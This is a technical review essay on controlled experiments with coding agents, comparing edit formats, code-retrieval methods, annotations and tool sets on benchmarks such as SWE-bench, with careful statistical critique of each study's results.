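Because they use fine-tuning, the experiments by Cheng and colleagues suit a company that trains its own model and can choose a format before teaching it. Most developers instead choose a format for a model that someone else has trained, and the tendencies it learned in training affect that choice. They need a comparison that leaves those tendencies in place and gives fair instructions for each format. The result will hold only for the model they tested.

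## Changing only the edit tool inside a working agent

In a working agent, the model can retry after a rejected edit, so an experiment on edit formats partly measures the effect of the tool's checks and error messages.

### Aider's unified diffs

Aider's *Unified diffs make GPT-4 Turbo less lazy* reports an early comparison of this kind. GPT-4 Turbo often left a comment such as "add logic here" in place of code. To provoke this, Aider's developer assembled 89 tasks from nine Python projects. Each task asks the model to move a method out of its class into a standalone function. The grader checks that the file is still valid Python and that the new function and the remaining class are about the right size, but it runs no tests.

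| Model | Search-and-replace | Unified diff |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 20% | 61% |
| GPT-4, June version | 26% | 59% |

The June model could not have scored above 72%, because the other files were too long for its context window.

Diff-XYZ later found the opposite order for most models, but Aider's diffs are unusual. They omit line numbers, and Aider applies each passage as a search and replace. In both conditions, Aider therefore finds the code by its quoted text, and the difference is in the notation.

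Besides changing the notation, the prompt for diffs told the model to rewrite whole blocks of code instead of single lines. Without that advice, editing errors rose by 30–50%. Aider also repairs faulty diffs, for instance when the model forgets a plus sign or skips a comment. With these repairs switched off, editing errors were nine times as common on an older set of small exercises. The article gives no score for search-and-replace with the same advice, so the 41-point gain can only be attributed to the notation, advice and repairs together.

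The drop in lazy comments explains only part of that gain. GPT-4 Turbo solved about 36 more tasks with diffs, but the number of tasks with lazy comments fell only from 12 to 4. Many of the other failures with the original format may have been edits that didn't apply or that broke the file.

### SWE-agent's edit command and its syntax check

*SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) separated the edit command from the check attached to it. Its agent reads a file through a viewer with numbered lines. To edit, the model gives a start line, an end line and the new text, and the viewer shows the result. Before saving the change, the harness runs a linter. If the linter finds a serious error, such as broken indentation, the harness discards the edit, shows the model the error and asks it to try again.

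The team ran GPT-4 Turbo on the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite in three versions:

| Editing setup | Resolved | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No edit command, only the shell | 10.3% | 31 |
| Edit command without the linter | 15.0% | 45 |
| Edit command with the linter | 18.0% | 54 |

Without the edit command, the model had to overwrite whole files or use `sed`, a shell utility that is awkward for multi-line changes. Neither method shows the model the edited file. The gain of 14 tasks from the edit command therefore combines the effects of a more convenient notation and better feedback.

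The linter changes the feedback but not the notation, and the agent solved nine more tasks with it. Two equally good agents, tested on separate sets of 300 tasks, would differ by at least nine tasks about a third of the time. A paired test could be more decisive, but it requires the results for each task. Yang and colleagues also found that the tasks an agent solves can change considerably from run to run, even when its average score hardly changes.

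Their logs give another reason to think that the feedback mattered. On the full benchmark, 51.7% of runs included at least one edit that the linter rejected. An attempt to edit had a 90.5% chance of eventually succeeding, but after one rejection the chance fell to 57.2%. Part of that fall must be because harder edits are more likely to fail. Still, when GPT-4o sorted the unsolved Lite runs by cause, it attributed 23.4% to a chain of failed edits. In their study of 2025 models, Jiang and colleagues traced under 2% of failures to implementation and execution. The categories differ, but trouble with editing seems to have become much rarer.

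### Line hashes on 16 models

The best-known recent experiment is in Can Bölük's *I Improved 15 LLMs at Coding in One Afternoon* (2026). Bölük maintains oh-my-pi, a harness derived from Pi, and compared three edit tools in it. One took patches in OpenAI's style, one replaced exact strings, and one used line hashes, a format Bölük calls "hashline".

In this format, the model identifies each line it wants to edit by a label, which combines the line's number with a short code computed from its content (the hash). It can replace line `2:f1`, replace everything from `1:a3` to `3:0e`, or insert text after `3:0e`. The harness will almost always refuse the edit if someone has changed the line or inserted a line above it.

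The line number tells identical lines apart, such as two closing braces, and the hash helps detect whether a line has changed since the model read it. Two hexadecimal characters allow only 256 codes, so a changed line will sometimes keep its old one. Bölük also argues that a model able to recall an arbitrary tag probably knows which line it is editing.

The tasks came from the source code of React, a JavaScript library for user interfaces. A script took a random file and inserted a small bug, such as a swapped operator, a true flipped to false, or a removed early return. The prompt then described the problem in plain English. One prompt contained the file name and an instruction to restore a guard clause missing from the function `useCommitFilteringAndNavigation`.

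Each model attempted 180 tasks three times with each format, starting a fresh session for each attempt. It had tools for reading, editing and writing files. When the agent stopped, a program formatted both its file and the original, then compared them. The experiment cost about $300, or little more than a cent per attempt, so most sessions must have been short.

In the most quoted result, Grok Code Fast 1 rose from 6.7% with patches to 68.3% with line hashes. That comparison leaves out string replacement, which most harnesses already use. Bölük does compare line hashes with string replacement for Gemini 3 Flash, where line hashes scored 78.3%, only 5 points higher. Line hashes beat patches for 14 of the 16 models, according to the count in pi.dev's *pi linehash edit*, and matched or beat string replacement for most.

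Patches did badly largely because models often could not write them correctly. Grok 4's patches failed 50.7% of the time and GLM-4.7's 46.2%. Retries also cost money because they use output tokens. Grok 4 Fast used 61% fewer output tokens with line hashes, which Bölük attributes to the model no longer getting into retry loops.

Bölük also cites Aider's comparison, but gives the June GPT-4's rise from 26% to 59% as GPT-4 Turbo's.

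### What the React experiment controls

Retrieval hardly matters and the repair is easy, because the prompt names the file, usually names the function, and nearly states the fix. The model mostly has to read some code and express a small change, which makes the task a good choice for testing edit formats. If anything, the design understates the differences between formats, because a model that struggled with the edit tool could still overwrite the file with the write tool.

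A model succeeds if it restores the original file. A model that fixes the bug in another valid way fails, though this should be uncommon with bugs this mechanical. Unlike running tests, comparing the result with the original file also catches lines that the model accidentally deleted from parts of the file that no test covers.

The experiment covers one language and only small changes, so it can't show how well line hashes would work for a 200-line rewrite. The labels also add input tokens to every line the model reads. The developer antirez, who built a similar tool for DeepSeek v4 Flash, found significant savings when the agent deletes long passages, because it no longer has to copy them, but did not measure the total.

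Bölük also wrote the winning format. pi.dev notes this when presenting its own line-hash tool, and adds that Bölük's numbers do not measure that tool. An author's interest in one format can affect how carefully they write each tool's instructions, though it need not distort the scores. Diff-XYZ showed that a short description of a format can more than double a model's score. Grok's 6.7% is therefore its score on patches with oh-my-pi's instructions, and better instructions might have raised it.

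The sample may be smaller than the 540 attempts per model and format suggest. A score from 540 attempts can be any multiple of 1/540, but 6.7%, 68.3%, 78.3% and the 73.3% implied for Gemini with string replacement all match multiples of 1/60. Each had about a one-in-nine chance of doing so by accident. If the scores rest on 60 tasks, Gemini's gain was a lead of 47 tasks to 44, which could easily be luck. Grok's gain would still be large, at 41 tasks to 4.

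### A replication in three languages

In *Hashline vs Replace*, the developer nwyin tried to confirm the result before adopting line hashes in another harness, tau. As before, a script inserted small bugs into existing code, this time in Python, TypeScript and Rust, with 20 tasks per language. Each of three models attempted every task once with string replacement and once with line hashes. The test did not include patches.

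The table gives the number of tasks solved out of 20, with string replacement first and line hashes second:

| Model | Python | TypeScript | Rust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 19 / 14 | 16 / 17 | 19 / 18 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 18 / 17 | 17 / 17 | 17 / 18 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 13 / 10 | 15 / 14 | 9 / 11 |
| All three | 50 / 41 | 48 / 48 | 45 / 47 |

String replacement leads 143 to 136 overall, and the lead comes entirely from Python. Python uses indentation to mark where a block of code ends, and nwyin suggests that this makes edits by line label more error-prone. This is plausible because in string replacement the model copies the old lines, including their indentation, just before it writes the new ones, while with a label it has to recall the indentation from earlier in its context.

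The two conditions ran at different times. The line-hash scores come "from earlier runs", and nwyin had since added fuzzy matching to tau, which lets string replacement succeed despite small differences in whitespace. That could have favoured string replacement, so nwyin checked the logs of 134 edits and found that fuzzy matching was never used. This suggests that fuzzy matching didn't affect the comparison, although the logs probably cover only some of the runs, since they contain 114 successful edits and string replacement solved 143 tasks. Fuzzy matching is the only change nwyin mentions, but the prompts or the hosted models could also have changed between the runs, and a log of fuzzy matches wouldn't show that.

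Of 20 failed string replacements in the same logs, about 11 quoted code that did not exist and only one had a whitespace problem. About eight included line numbers in the text to be replaced. nwyin calls this a model bug, but presumably the models copied the numbers from tau's view of the file. A file view without numbers might have prevented these failures, so the view is also part of the experimental condition.

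### Nineteen tasks against fourteen

Gemini succeeded on 19 of 20 Python tasks (95%) with string replacement and 14 (70%) with line hashes. This looks like the strongest evidence against line hashes.

Chance alone would distribute the seven failures at least this unevenly about 9% of the time (p = 0.09), according to Fisher's exact test, which treats the two conditions as separate groups of 20.

If both conditions used the same 20 tasks, a paired comparison is possible. nwyin's article doesn't give the results task by task, but the totals leave only two possibilities, depending on the one task that Gemini failed with string replacement:

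| The task that string replacement failed | Tasks won only by string replacement | Tasks won only by line hashes | McNemar p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line hashes failed it too | 5 | 0 | 0.06 |
| Line hashes solved it | 6 | 1 | 0.13 |

Neither reaches the usual threshold of 0.05. This was also the largest difference among nine comparisons, and nine comparisons would produce about one p-value as low as 0.09 even if the formats were equally good. nwyin makes the same point in a closing disclaimer about the small sample.

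With 20 tasks, a format has to win at least six and lose none for the p-value to fall below 0.05, which is a gap of 30 points. Bölük measured a gain of 5 points for Gemini over string replacement, or one task in 20, so the replication could not have confirmed or refuted an effect of that size. On TypeScript, the language closest to Bölük's JavaScript, Gemini solved one more task with line hashes, the same 5-point gain.

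### Feedback from a language server

nwyin explains the disagreement differently. A language server is a program that analyses code in the background and reports errors, as in the red underlining of a code editor. According to nwyin, Bölük's benchmark passed such reports to the model and tau did not, so Bölük's models had errors to correct against. The reports would then be a confound if they helped one format more than another.

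nwyin offers no evidence that the feedback was on, and Bölük's article doesn't mention a language server. The tools it lists are for reading, editing and writing. That doesn't rule the feedback out, because a harness can add error reports to the edit tool's reply without giving the model a separate tool. The README of oh-my-pi, in a later version, advertises "LSP wired into every write" (LSP is the protocol that language servers use). But the example under that heading is about renaming, and users can restrict which tools are active. The published descriptions therefore leave open what the models saw in February.

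The effect of the edit format may depend on whether the agent gets automatic feedback from a language server, because that feedback could help correct more edits with line hashes than with string replacement. If a model misquotes the old code, string replacement rejects the edit, which exposes the mistake without a language server. If a model using line hashes selects one line too many and deletes a closing brace, every hash it cites is valid, so the tool accepts the edit and only a syntax check would catch the missing brace.

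nwyin's own results fit this only partly. Without a language server, line hashes lost on Python but drew level on TypeScript and came out slightly ahead on Rust. If they depended heavily on error feedback, they should have lost in all three languages. SWE-agent's linter shows that automatic checks may be worth a few points with a single format, but Yang and colleagues didn't test whether the benefit differs between formats. To find out, someone would have to run both formats with the feedback on and off.

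Newer tools have the same problem. *CODESTRUCT* (Kim, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on SWE-bench Verified with tools that let the agent read and edit code by naming a function or class instead of quoting text. The edit tool also checks the syntax of each change, and the read tool returns complete functions or classes, so a higher score could come from any of these three features.

### What the two experiments support together

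Bölük's and nwyin's studies conflict less than their headlines do, because Bölük's largest effects involve patches, which nwyin did not test. Those effects show that testing a model with a format it can't write may hide most of its ability. The gap for Grok Code Fast 1 is far too large to be chance, and a benchmark that gave every model the same patch tool would have rated the model as nearly useless.

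The evidence doesn't establish whether string replacement or line hashes work better. nwyin concludes that edit format is not the bottleneck for current models and that the choice of model matters more. This is reasonable for two formats that the models can already write, and the table supports it. In most cases, Gemini's lead over GPT-4.1-mini was larger than the difference between the two formats. The conclusion would be wrong as a general rule, because Grok lost over 60 points with patches.

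Later users of line hashes have mostly adopted the idea without repeating the comparison, and the format keeps changing. nwyin's labels look like `4#WB`, while those in Bölük's article look like `2:f1`. According to oh-my-pi's *Changelog* (2026), a release on 22 May changed the symbols in the edit commands, and version 15.5.13 then replaced them with words such as `replace` and `insert before`. Since that version, any change to a file also invalidates every label the model has seen for it, which could bring back some of the retries that line hashes were meant to avoid. A test of oh-my-pi's current edit tool would therefore not replicate the February experiment, even with the same models and tasks.

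## Changing how the agent finds code while the rest stays fixed

Researchers control retrieval in three ways. They can give the model the correct files, known from the human fix, which is called an oracle setting. They can run a fixed search program once per task and give the model whatever it returns. Or they can let the agent search for itself and change one thing about that search, such as a tool or the text it searches. Supplying files gives full control only if the model writes a single reply, because an agent that can run commands can still search for other files with `grep`.

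### Files supplied in advance

Jimenez and colleagues used both kinds of supplied files when they introduced SWE-bench. Their fixed retriever was BM25, a standard formula that ranks documents by the words they share with a query and gives rare words more weight. They used the issue text as the query and added the top-ranked files to the prompt up to a token limit. Claude 2 resolved 4.8% of tasks with the oracle files and about 2% with the files BM25 retrieved.

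Poor search explains part of this gap. With a limit of 27,000 tokens, BM25 found none of the files that needed editing in almost half of the tasks. But the two conditions also differed in how much irrelevant code the model had to read, and this mattered too:

| Token limit | Average share of correct files found | Claude 2's resolve rate |
|---|---|---|
| 13,000 | 29.58% | 1.96% |
| 27,000 | 44.41% | 1.87% |
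| 50,000 | 51.06% | 1.22% |

With a higher limit, BM25 found more of the right files, but Claude 2 fixed fewer bugs. Changing the limit therefore can't isolate the effect of finding more correct files, because it also lengthens the prompt. Padding the oracle files with irrelevant ones to match the length of BM25's output would leave the presence of the right files as the only difference. The oracle setting also isn't a strict upper bound on what retrieval can do, since the edited files may not contain all the code needed to understand the bug.

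Both settings are still in use. *SWE-Opt* (2026), a benchmark for making code faster, supplies either the files that the developer's patch changed or the results of a BM25 search with fixed parameters.

### Telling a working agent where the bug is

Fault localization methods take a bug report or a failing test and rank the places in the code most likely to contain the bug. Shi, Yang and Chen (2026), in *From Finding to Fixing*, tested whether these rankings help an agent that can also search the code itself. They ran mini-SWE-agent with three models on SWE-bench Verified and on 854 Java bugs from Defects4J, first without help and then with a method's list of suspicious locations added to the prompt. They tested three methods on each benchmark, for a total of 18 comparisons.

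The resolve rate fell in 17 of the 18 comparisons, with changes ranging from −4.45 to +0.40 points. None of the changes was significant after a correction for running 18 tests. The three methods tested with each model and benchmark share one baseline run, so a baseline that scored high by luck would make all three look harmful. Chance could therefore produce 17 falls more easily than if each comparison had its own baseline.

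The lists could add little because the agents mostly found the right file anyway. Without a list, they opened a file from the human fix in 88.6% to 99.4% of tasks, depending on the model and benchmark. With a list, they opened one 0.11 to 2.04 steps sooner on average.

Shi and colleagues' results also show how misleading this experiment would be without a baseline. When given a list of likely bug locations from the localization method AutoFL, GPT-5.6 Luna fixed 79.2% of the Java bugs for which AutoFL ranked a correct location first, and 62.5% of those for which it found none. Without the list, the same model fixed 79.2% and 63.0% of the same two groups. The gap between the groups is therefore not evidence that accurate localization helps, since bugs that are easy to find tend to be easy to fix.

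Wrong locations sometimes made results much worse. Another method, OrcaLoca, found no correct location for 106 of the SWE-bench issues, and its lists lowered GPT-5.6 Luna's resolve rate on those issues from 60.4% to 48.1%.

Shi and colleagues also tested the oracle setting inside the agent, giving GPT-5.6 Luna the correct file, the correct function or class, a description of the bug's cause, or the last two together. Accurate locations reduced token use by up to 39.2%, and they seemed to help more when the issue gave few clues about where to look. Describing the cause raised the resolve rate above what locations alone achieved. The system in *SHERLOC* (2026), for example, passes SWE-agent and OpenHands a root cause and a solution idea along with each location, so if an agent does better with such a report, the reason may not be better search.

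### Several retrievers, one frozen agent

*CodeGrep* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared retrievers by putting each one's results into the prompt of one unchanged agent. The paper's own retriever, also called CodeGrep, is a 14-billion-parameter model trained to search a repository for up to three rounds and return a short list of files. The agent was OpenHands with a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, run on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified.

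Without a list of files, this agent resolved 25.8% of tasks. Others had published 25.2% ± 0.7 for the same configuration, so the baseline was not artificially weak. Chen and colleagues then added a list of files found by BM25, Jina (an embedding model that searches by meaning), or CodeGrep. The BM25 and CodeGrep lists had identical formats.

| Source of the list | Resolved | Tokens per resolved task |
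|---|---|---|
| No list | 25.8% | 631,000 |
| BM25 | 25.2% | 763,000 |
| Jina | 25.8% | 587,000 |
| CodeGrep | 27.0% | 514,000 |

Chen and colleagues call CodeGrep's gain in resolve rate small but reproducible. The agent solved 135 tasks with CodeGrep and 129 without it. It solved 96 tasks in both conditions, 39 only with CodeGrep, and 33 only without it. A McNemar test on that split gives p ≈ 0.56. Two earlier versions of CodeGrep also beat the baseline, but they were compared with the same single baseline run.

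The token savings are more convincing, though the table overstates them. Each average covers only the tasks solved in that condition, so the averages cover different tasks. On the 96 tasks that the agent solved both with and without CodeGrep's list, the saving was 15% instead of 19%. The same correction raises BM25's increase in token use from 21% to 38.6%. The counts also appear to leave out the tokens CodeGrep used for its own search. Shi and colleagues did count this overhead for their localization methods and found that it often exceeded the savings.

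According to Chen and colleagues, retrieval begins to help once its precision, the share of suggested files that are relevant, passes a threshold somewhere between 0.45 and 0.68. Their results fit this poorly, since Jina had a precision of 0.445 and saved 7% of tokens, while the first version of CodeGrep had a precision of 0.641 and saved less than 1%.

The agent also kept its own search tools. Without a list, it spent much of its run on one Django task looking for "oauth2", a name from the reporter's example that doesn't occur in Django, and gave up after 74 actions. With CodeGrep's list, it opened the right file at its sixth action and finished in 15, but it still used `grep` to find the class. The experiment therefore measures what a list adds to the agent's own search. It didn't include a list of random files to test whether merely having a list changes the agent's behaviour. Runs on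 unsolved tasks were shorter with every retriever, even BM25, which hints that it does.

BM25's poor performance is also specific to how Chen's team set it up, with default parameters and a deliberately simple way of splitting text into words. *Embeddings vs. Grep* (Xue, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which tested retrievers without an agent, shows how much such choices matter. It scored each ranking from 0 to 1 by how close the correct files came to the top. On issues from SWE-bench Verified, an embedding model led BM25 by 0.121 when BM25 searched files in pieces of 1,000 characters, but by only 0.034 when it searched whole files. The lead rose again to 0.165 if edited test files counted as correct answers.

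Xue and colleagues then had a language model add likely identifiers and file names to each query. This raised BM25's score by 0.11 to 0.19, enough to match or beat the embedding model on all four sets of Python queries. An agent does something similar when it reads an issue and guesses which function name to search for, which may be why agents do so well with `grep`.

### Structural notes in the code

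Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Static Structure Do Code Agents Need?*, left the agent's search tools alone and changed the text they search. Their system, CodeAnchor, analyses a repository in advance and writes what it finds into the source files as comments. In the `price.py` example, a note might look like this:

```python
# function total
# used by: checkout, print_receipt
def total(prices, discount):
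```

Lin and colleagues used OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.1-codex and kept its loop, tools and prompt the same. The prompt never mentioned the notes. They switched off editing and testing and asked the agent only for a ranked list of locations. They mainly studied how the agent navigated and how consistent its runs were, but they also measured accuracy as the share of tasks in which the agent's top five functions included every function that the human fix changed.

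On 274 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, the notes raised this share from 83.2% to 85.4%, a gain of six tasks (p = 0.041). The agent made 1.6 fewer tool calls per task but read 9.9% more input tokens, because the notes take up space. The share of tasks in which its first-ranked file was correct fell by 1.5 points. On SWE-bench Verified, the gain in functions was 1.2 points.

The notes may help consistency more than accuracy. Lin and colleagues ran both conditions ten times on 50 Lite tasks, favoring tasks where the conditions had disagreed. With the notes, the average rose from 74.0% to 77.2%, and the standard deviation between runs fell from 4.3 to 2.2 points.

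To test whether better locations led to better repairs, they took the 80 Verified tasks on which the two conditions had named different functions and passed each list to the same repair agent. The agent fixed 38 tasks with the baseline's lists and 48 with the lists from annotated code, including all of the same 38. The 10 additional fixes would be about two percentage points on the full benchmark. Gains without any losses are unusual, since all 18 of Shi and colleagues' comparisons had both.

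CodeAnchor changes less than most interventions, but it still changes two parts of the search at once. Its notes affect what the agent learns after opening a file and, because `grep` also matches words in the notes, which files the search returns. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate these effects. They also didn't test uninformative comments of the same length. Extra text alone probably doesn't explain the result, though, because adding notes on data flow and configuration raised input tokens to 30.5% above the baseline while the score on Lite stayed at 85.4%.

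The same paper compares plain Codex with LocAgent, an agent that searches a graph of the code's entities and their relationships. With the same model and limits, LocAgent found all the functions in 59.5% of the 274 tasks and Codex in 83.2%. This is good evidence that Codex was the better system for the job, but much weaker evidence about graphs, because LocAgent also has its own loop, prompts and tools, and GPT-5.1-codex was presumably trained to work in Codex. CodeAnchor's 2.2-point gain comes from adding much the same kind of structural information without replacing the agent.

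### Offering a tool and getting it used

Lin and colleagues chose comments partly because of a pilot on 20 tasks. In the pilot, the agent rarely used an optional tool for looking up which functions call which, and mostly relied on `grep`. If adding a tool like this doesn't change the resolve rate, that result alone can't show whether the information was useless or the agent never asked for it.

An experimenter can tell the agent to use the tool, but the instruction then becomes part of the change being tested. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents*, did this with CodeGraph, a popular tool that indexes a repository's functions and classes and the relationships between them. They added it to Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and to mini-SWE-agent with three models, and instructed the agents to prefer it over `grep` for finding and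 reading named pieces of code. They tested the agents on 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 87 from SWE-Bench Pro.

The agents used CodeGraph in 74% to 97.5% of tasks, depending on the setting, but mostly to read code or find where something was defined. Questions about relationships, such as what calls a function or what a change would affect, made up at most 1.6% of Claude Code's queries and 7.2% of mini-SWE-agent's. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether a map of those relationships helps, even though the map is the main thing CodeGraph offers over `grep`.

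Resolve rates hardly changed, except for a gain of 5.3 points with Qwen-3.5 Plus on Verified. Costs rose by 8% to 28% in four of the eight settings, more than the variation between repeated baseline runs could explain. No setting showed a clear drop in cost. With MiniMax-M3 on Verified, mini-SWE-agent made almost seven CodeGraph queries per task on top of nearly as many ordinary searches as before.

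Claude Code became more expensive because its main model took over exploration that it normally hands to subagents running Haiku 4.5, a cheaper model. With CodeGraph, calls to these subagents fell to zero, from 4.8 per task on Verified and 11.0 on Pro. The agent re-read far less code, but each CodeGraph query returned 8 to 17 times as many tokens as the agent's other searches, and the more expensive model now read all of them. Total tokens barely changed, while the cost rose by 8.3% on Verified (within the noise) and 12.2% on Pro. A developer deciding whether to install CodeGraph should count this as part of its effect. Testing whether structural search is more efficient would require holding delegation and reply length fixed.

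*Code Isn't Memory* (2026) runs one harness with and without two code-index tools and keeps the prompts identical. A drawback is that any recommendation to use the tools would also go to the agent that lacks them. It is safer to report the effect of offering a tool across all tasks, along with how often the agent used it and for what, than to compare only the tasks on which the agent used it. The agent decides when to use the tool and may do so mainly on hard tasks, so that comparison would undo the control.

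### Training each model with its own search tool

A model may also ignore a search tool, or use it badly, because it has had little practice with it. In *Small Agents with Semantic Search*, Lasbordes, Sinha and colleagues (2026) compared `grep` with colgrep, a tool that takes a description such as "where session token expiry is validated" and returns code with a similar meaning. They tried to equalise practice with the two tools, much as others had fine-tuned one copy of a model per edit format.

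A larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, first worked through about 13,500 search tasks with each tool. Each small model then learned from the demonstrations made with its own tool. Finally, in reinforcement learning, the models practised searching and earned rewards for naming the right files. The task was only to find the files, within ten turns. These are the F1 scores of Qwen3-1.7B on 300 issues in seven languages other than Python, averaged over five runs:

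| Training | `grep` | colgrep | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.38 | 29.39 | 17.01 |
| Demonstrations | 32.84 | 44.58 | 11.74 |
| Demonstrations and reinforcement learning | 50.16 | 54.00 | 3.84 |

Most of colgrep's initial advantage disappeared with training. Testing only the untrained model would have given an accurate result for that model but greatly overstated how much better semantic search can be. The tool mattered more when the training lacked variety. When the demonstrations were in Python only, rather than in all the languages, scores on the other languages were lower by an average of 14.9 points with `grep` and 2.1 with colgrep. With `grep`, the model has to guess what the code looks like in each language, whereas colgrep's retriever matches the query to the code.

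The ranking also depends on whether the search is scored by file or by function. On SWE-bench Lite after all the training, colgrep led on files by 67.29 to 63.75, but `grep` led on functions by 25.05 to 9.53. Lasbordes and colleagues suggest that exact matching helps pick out one function within a relevant file. colgrep can also filter by exact text, but the trained model rarely used that option.

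Matched training leaves several differences between the agents. The colgrep agent still had a terminal in which it could run `grep`, so the comparison is between having both tools and having only `grep`. The prompts advised the colgrep agent to begin with a broad search and the `grep` agent to begin with specific words from the issue. Both agents had a limit of ten turns, but in a version of the training that penalised extra turns, the colgrep agent settled on about two searches per task, while the `grep` agent kept using more turns.

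All of these models have fewer than two billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to the models most developers use. In Xue and colleagues' test with full agents on 96 tasks, the choice of language model mattered more than the choice of search tool. The way a harness delivers search results can also matter. *Is Grep All You Need?* (2026) tested this on questions about long chat histories, not code. When results came directly into the conversation, `grep` beat embedding search for every combination of model and harness, and Codex with GPT-5.4 answered 93.1% of questions correctly using `grep`. When Codex with GPT-5.4 had to get results through programmatic tool calls, it answered 55.2% correctly with `grep` and 67.2% with embedding search.

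## Changing the tool set or the handling of context within one agent loop

Edit tools and search tools are part of a larger choice about which tools to give the model. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) varied that choice, along with planning and the handling of long conversations, in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*. They wrote their own harness because many existing ones tie these features together too closely to change one at a time.

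### One loop and 176 settings

Fan and colleagues kept the agent loop fixed, with at most 300 steps per run, and varied three components around it:

- The action space is either a set of eight tools or the shell alone. The eight tools read, write, edit, list and search files, open a web address and run shell commands.
- Planning is a to-do list that the model updates through a tool and that the harness shows it again before every turn. Switching planning off removes the list, the tool and the instructions about them.
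- Context handling has five versions. In the plainest, a run ends with an error when the conversation outgrows the context window. The others replace old tool output with a short note, do the same but let the model recall the original, summarize the oldest part of the conversation, or combine all of these.

The models were Nemotron-3 in three sizes (30, 120 and 550 billion parameters) and Mistral-Medium-3.5. Each ran on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified and the 89 of Terminal-Bench 2.1. Combining five kinds of context handling with four window sizes, from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens, gives 20 settings. Two more settings use the combined strategy at 128,000 tokens, one with planning switched off and the other with only the shell as a tool. Across four models and two benchmarks, the 22 settings give 176 combinations.

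Fan and colleagues ran each task once per setting and compared settings with exact McNemar tests. They corrected for the number of tests by applying the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to each family of comparisons. The procedure sorts the family's *m* p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest *k* for which the *k*-th p-value is at most 0.05 × *k*/*m*, and treats the first *k* differences as significant. On average, no more than about 5% of these should be false positives. The context family has 64 tests per benchmark, while the tool and planning families have only four each.

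### Leaving only the shell

The table gives the share of tasks solved and the mean cost per task, with the full tool set first and the shell alone second:

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | Cost | Terminal-Bench | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 25.2% / 10.2% | $0.09 / $0.03 | 13.5% / 3.4% | $0.14 / $0.02 |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 44.0% / 42.4% | $0.34 / $0.35 | 28.1% / 23.6% | $0.28 / $0.41 |
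| Nemotron-3 550B | 65.8% / 69.4% | $2.33 / $1.11 | 44.9% / 50.6% | $2.43 / $1.70 |
| Mistral-Medium-3.5 | 68.6% / 45.4% | $3.14 / $1.72 | 37.1% / 43.8% | $2.22 / $2.75 |

On SWE-bench Verified, the losses of the 30B model and Mistral and the gain of the 550B model are all significant. On Terminal-Bench, only the 30B model's loss is significant. Mistral's result reverses there, with 39 tasks against 33, but that lead could be due to chance. Still, a true loss of 23 points, like the one on SWE-bench Verified, would be unlikely to produce a six-task lead, so the effect of the tool set on Mistral seems to depend on the kind of task.

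To explain these numbers, Fan and colleagues had GPT-5.5 label the purpose of each step in the runs. Its labels matched those of human annotators about 94% of the time.

The 30B model kept calling tools that it no longer had. On Terminal-Bench, 66% of its shell-only runs ended after such calls, and the average run shrank from 71 turns to 15. Fan and colleagues think the model was falling back on tool calls it had learned in training. If so, the experiment partly measures how well the tool names match that training, much as experiments on edit formats partly measure the model's familiarity with each format. A harness that returned a clear correction after an unknown call might have kept some of these runs from ending this way.

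When Mistral failed on SWE-bench with only the shell, it usually hadn't changed any code. It ended 32.8% of its shell-only runs without an edit, against 1.2% with the full tool set. Among the runs that did edit a file, about 67% succeeded with the shell and 69% with the tools. This suggests that Mistral could write a repair through the shell about as well as through the edit tool, though the comparison isn't controlled, since the runs that reached an edit may have had easier tasks. On Terminal-Bench, Mistral made 71.9% of its workspace actions through the shell even when it had all the tools, compared with 40.4% on SWE-bench, so removing the other tools took away less of what it normally used.

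The 550B model did more with each command. Its tool calls on SWE-bench fell from 98 to 67 per task, and its largest edit in a typical run grew from 18 lines to 54. It also returned to already-edited files 1.5 times per task instead of 4.6. The harness resends the conversation to the model at every turn, so shorter runs cost much less.

### Everything else that changes with the tools

Fan and colleagues warn that their switch changes more than the list of tools. With the full set, the system prompt names the tools to use for exploring and editing. The harness also blocks edits to files the model hasn't read and checks every edited Python file for errors such as undefined names. Edits made through the shell bypass both safeguards, and in the shell-only condition the shell's description changes to include a warning that nothing validates the model's edits. The comparison therefore measures the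 effect of the whole interface. Such a treatment is called bundled, because its parts always change together and the comparison can't separate their effects.

In the logs, a third of Mistral's shell-only runs never made an edit. The missing automatic check can't explain this, because the check runs only after an edit. The missing search and reading tools could explain it, and so could the new instructions.

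Xu, Saghir and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Is in the Interface*, tried to change only how the harness presents capabilities to the model, keeping the capabilities themselves constant. One of their six interfaces provided only the shell. Another, called Atomic, added simple tools for searching, viewing, replacing text and creating files, each with a direct equivalent in shell commands. They ran three models ten times on each of 65 tasks from SWE-bench Live and found broadly similar resolve rates for all six interfaces.

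The simple tools did make the weakest model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, more consistent. Xu and colleagues measured consistency as the chance that *k* attempts at a task, drawn from the *n* they had run, all succeeded. If *c* of the *n* attempts succeeded, this is

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts from *n*. Suppose an agent solves each of two tasks in five of ten attempts. Its resolve rate is 50%, but its pass^5 is only 1/252, or 0.4%. If it always solved one task and never the other, the resolve rate would still be 50%, and pass^5 would be 50% too. For Qwen, the simple tools raised pass^5 from 0.046 to 0.106. They also cut its broken edits from 1.64 to 0.19 per run and its malformed commands from 0.96 to 0.01. The two stronger models rarely made such mistakes and gained much less, while the tools increased their token use.

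Neither of those stronger models lost nearly as much as Mistral's 23 points when it had only the shell. Xu and colleagues used different models and tasks, so their result doesn't refute Fan's, but it is a reason not to assume that removing file tools normally causes a loss as large as Mistral's.

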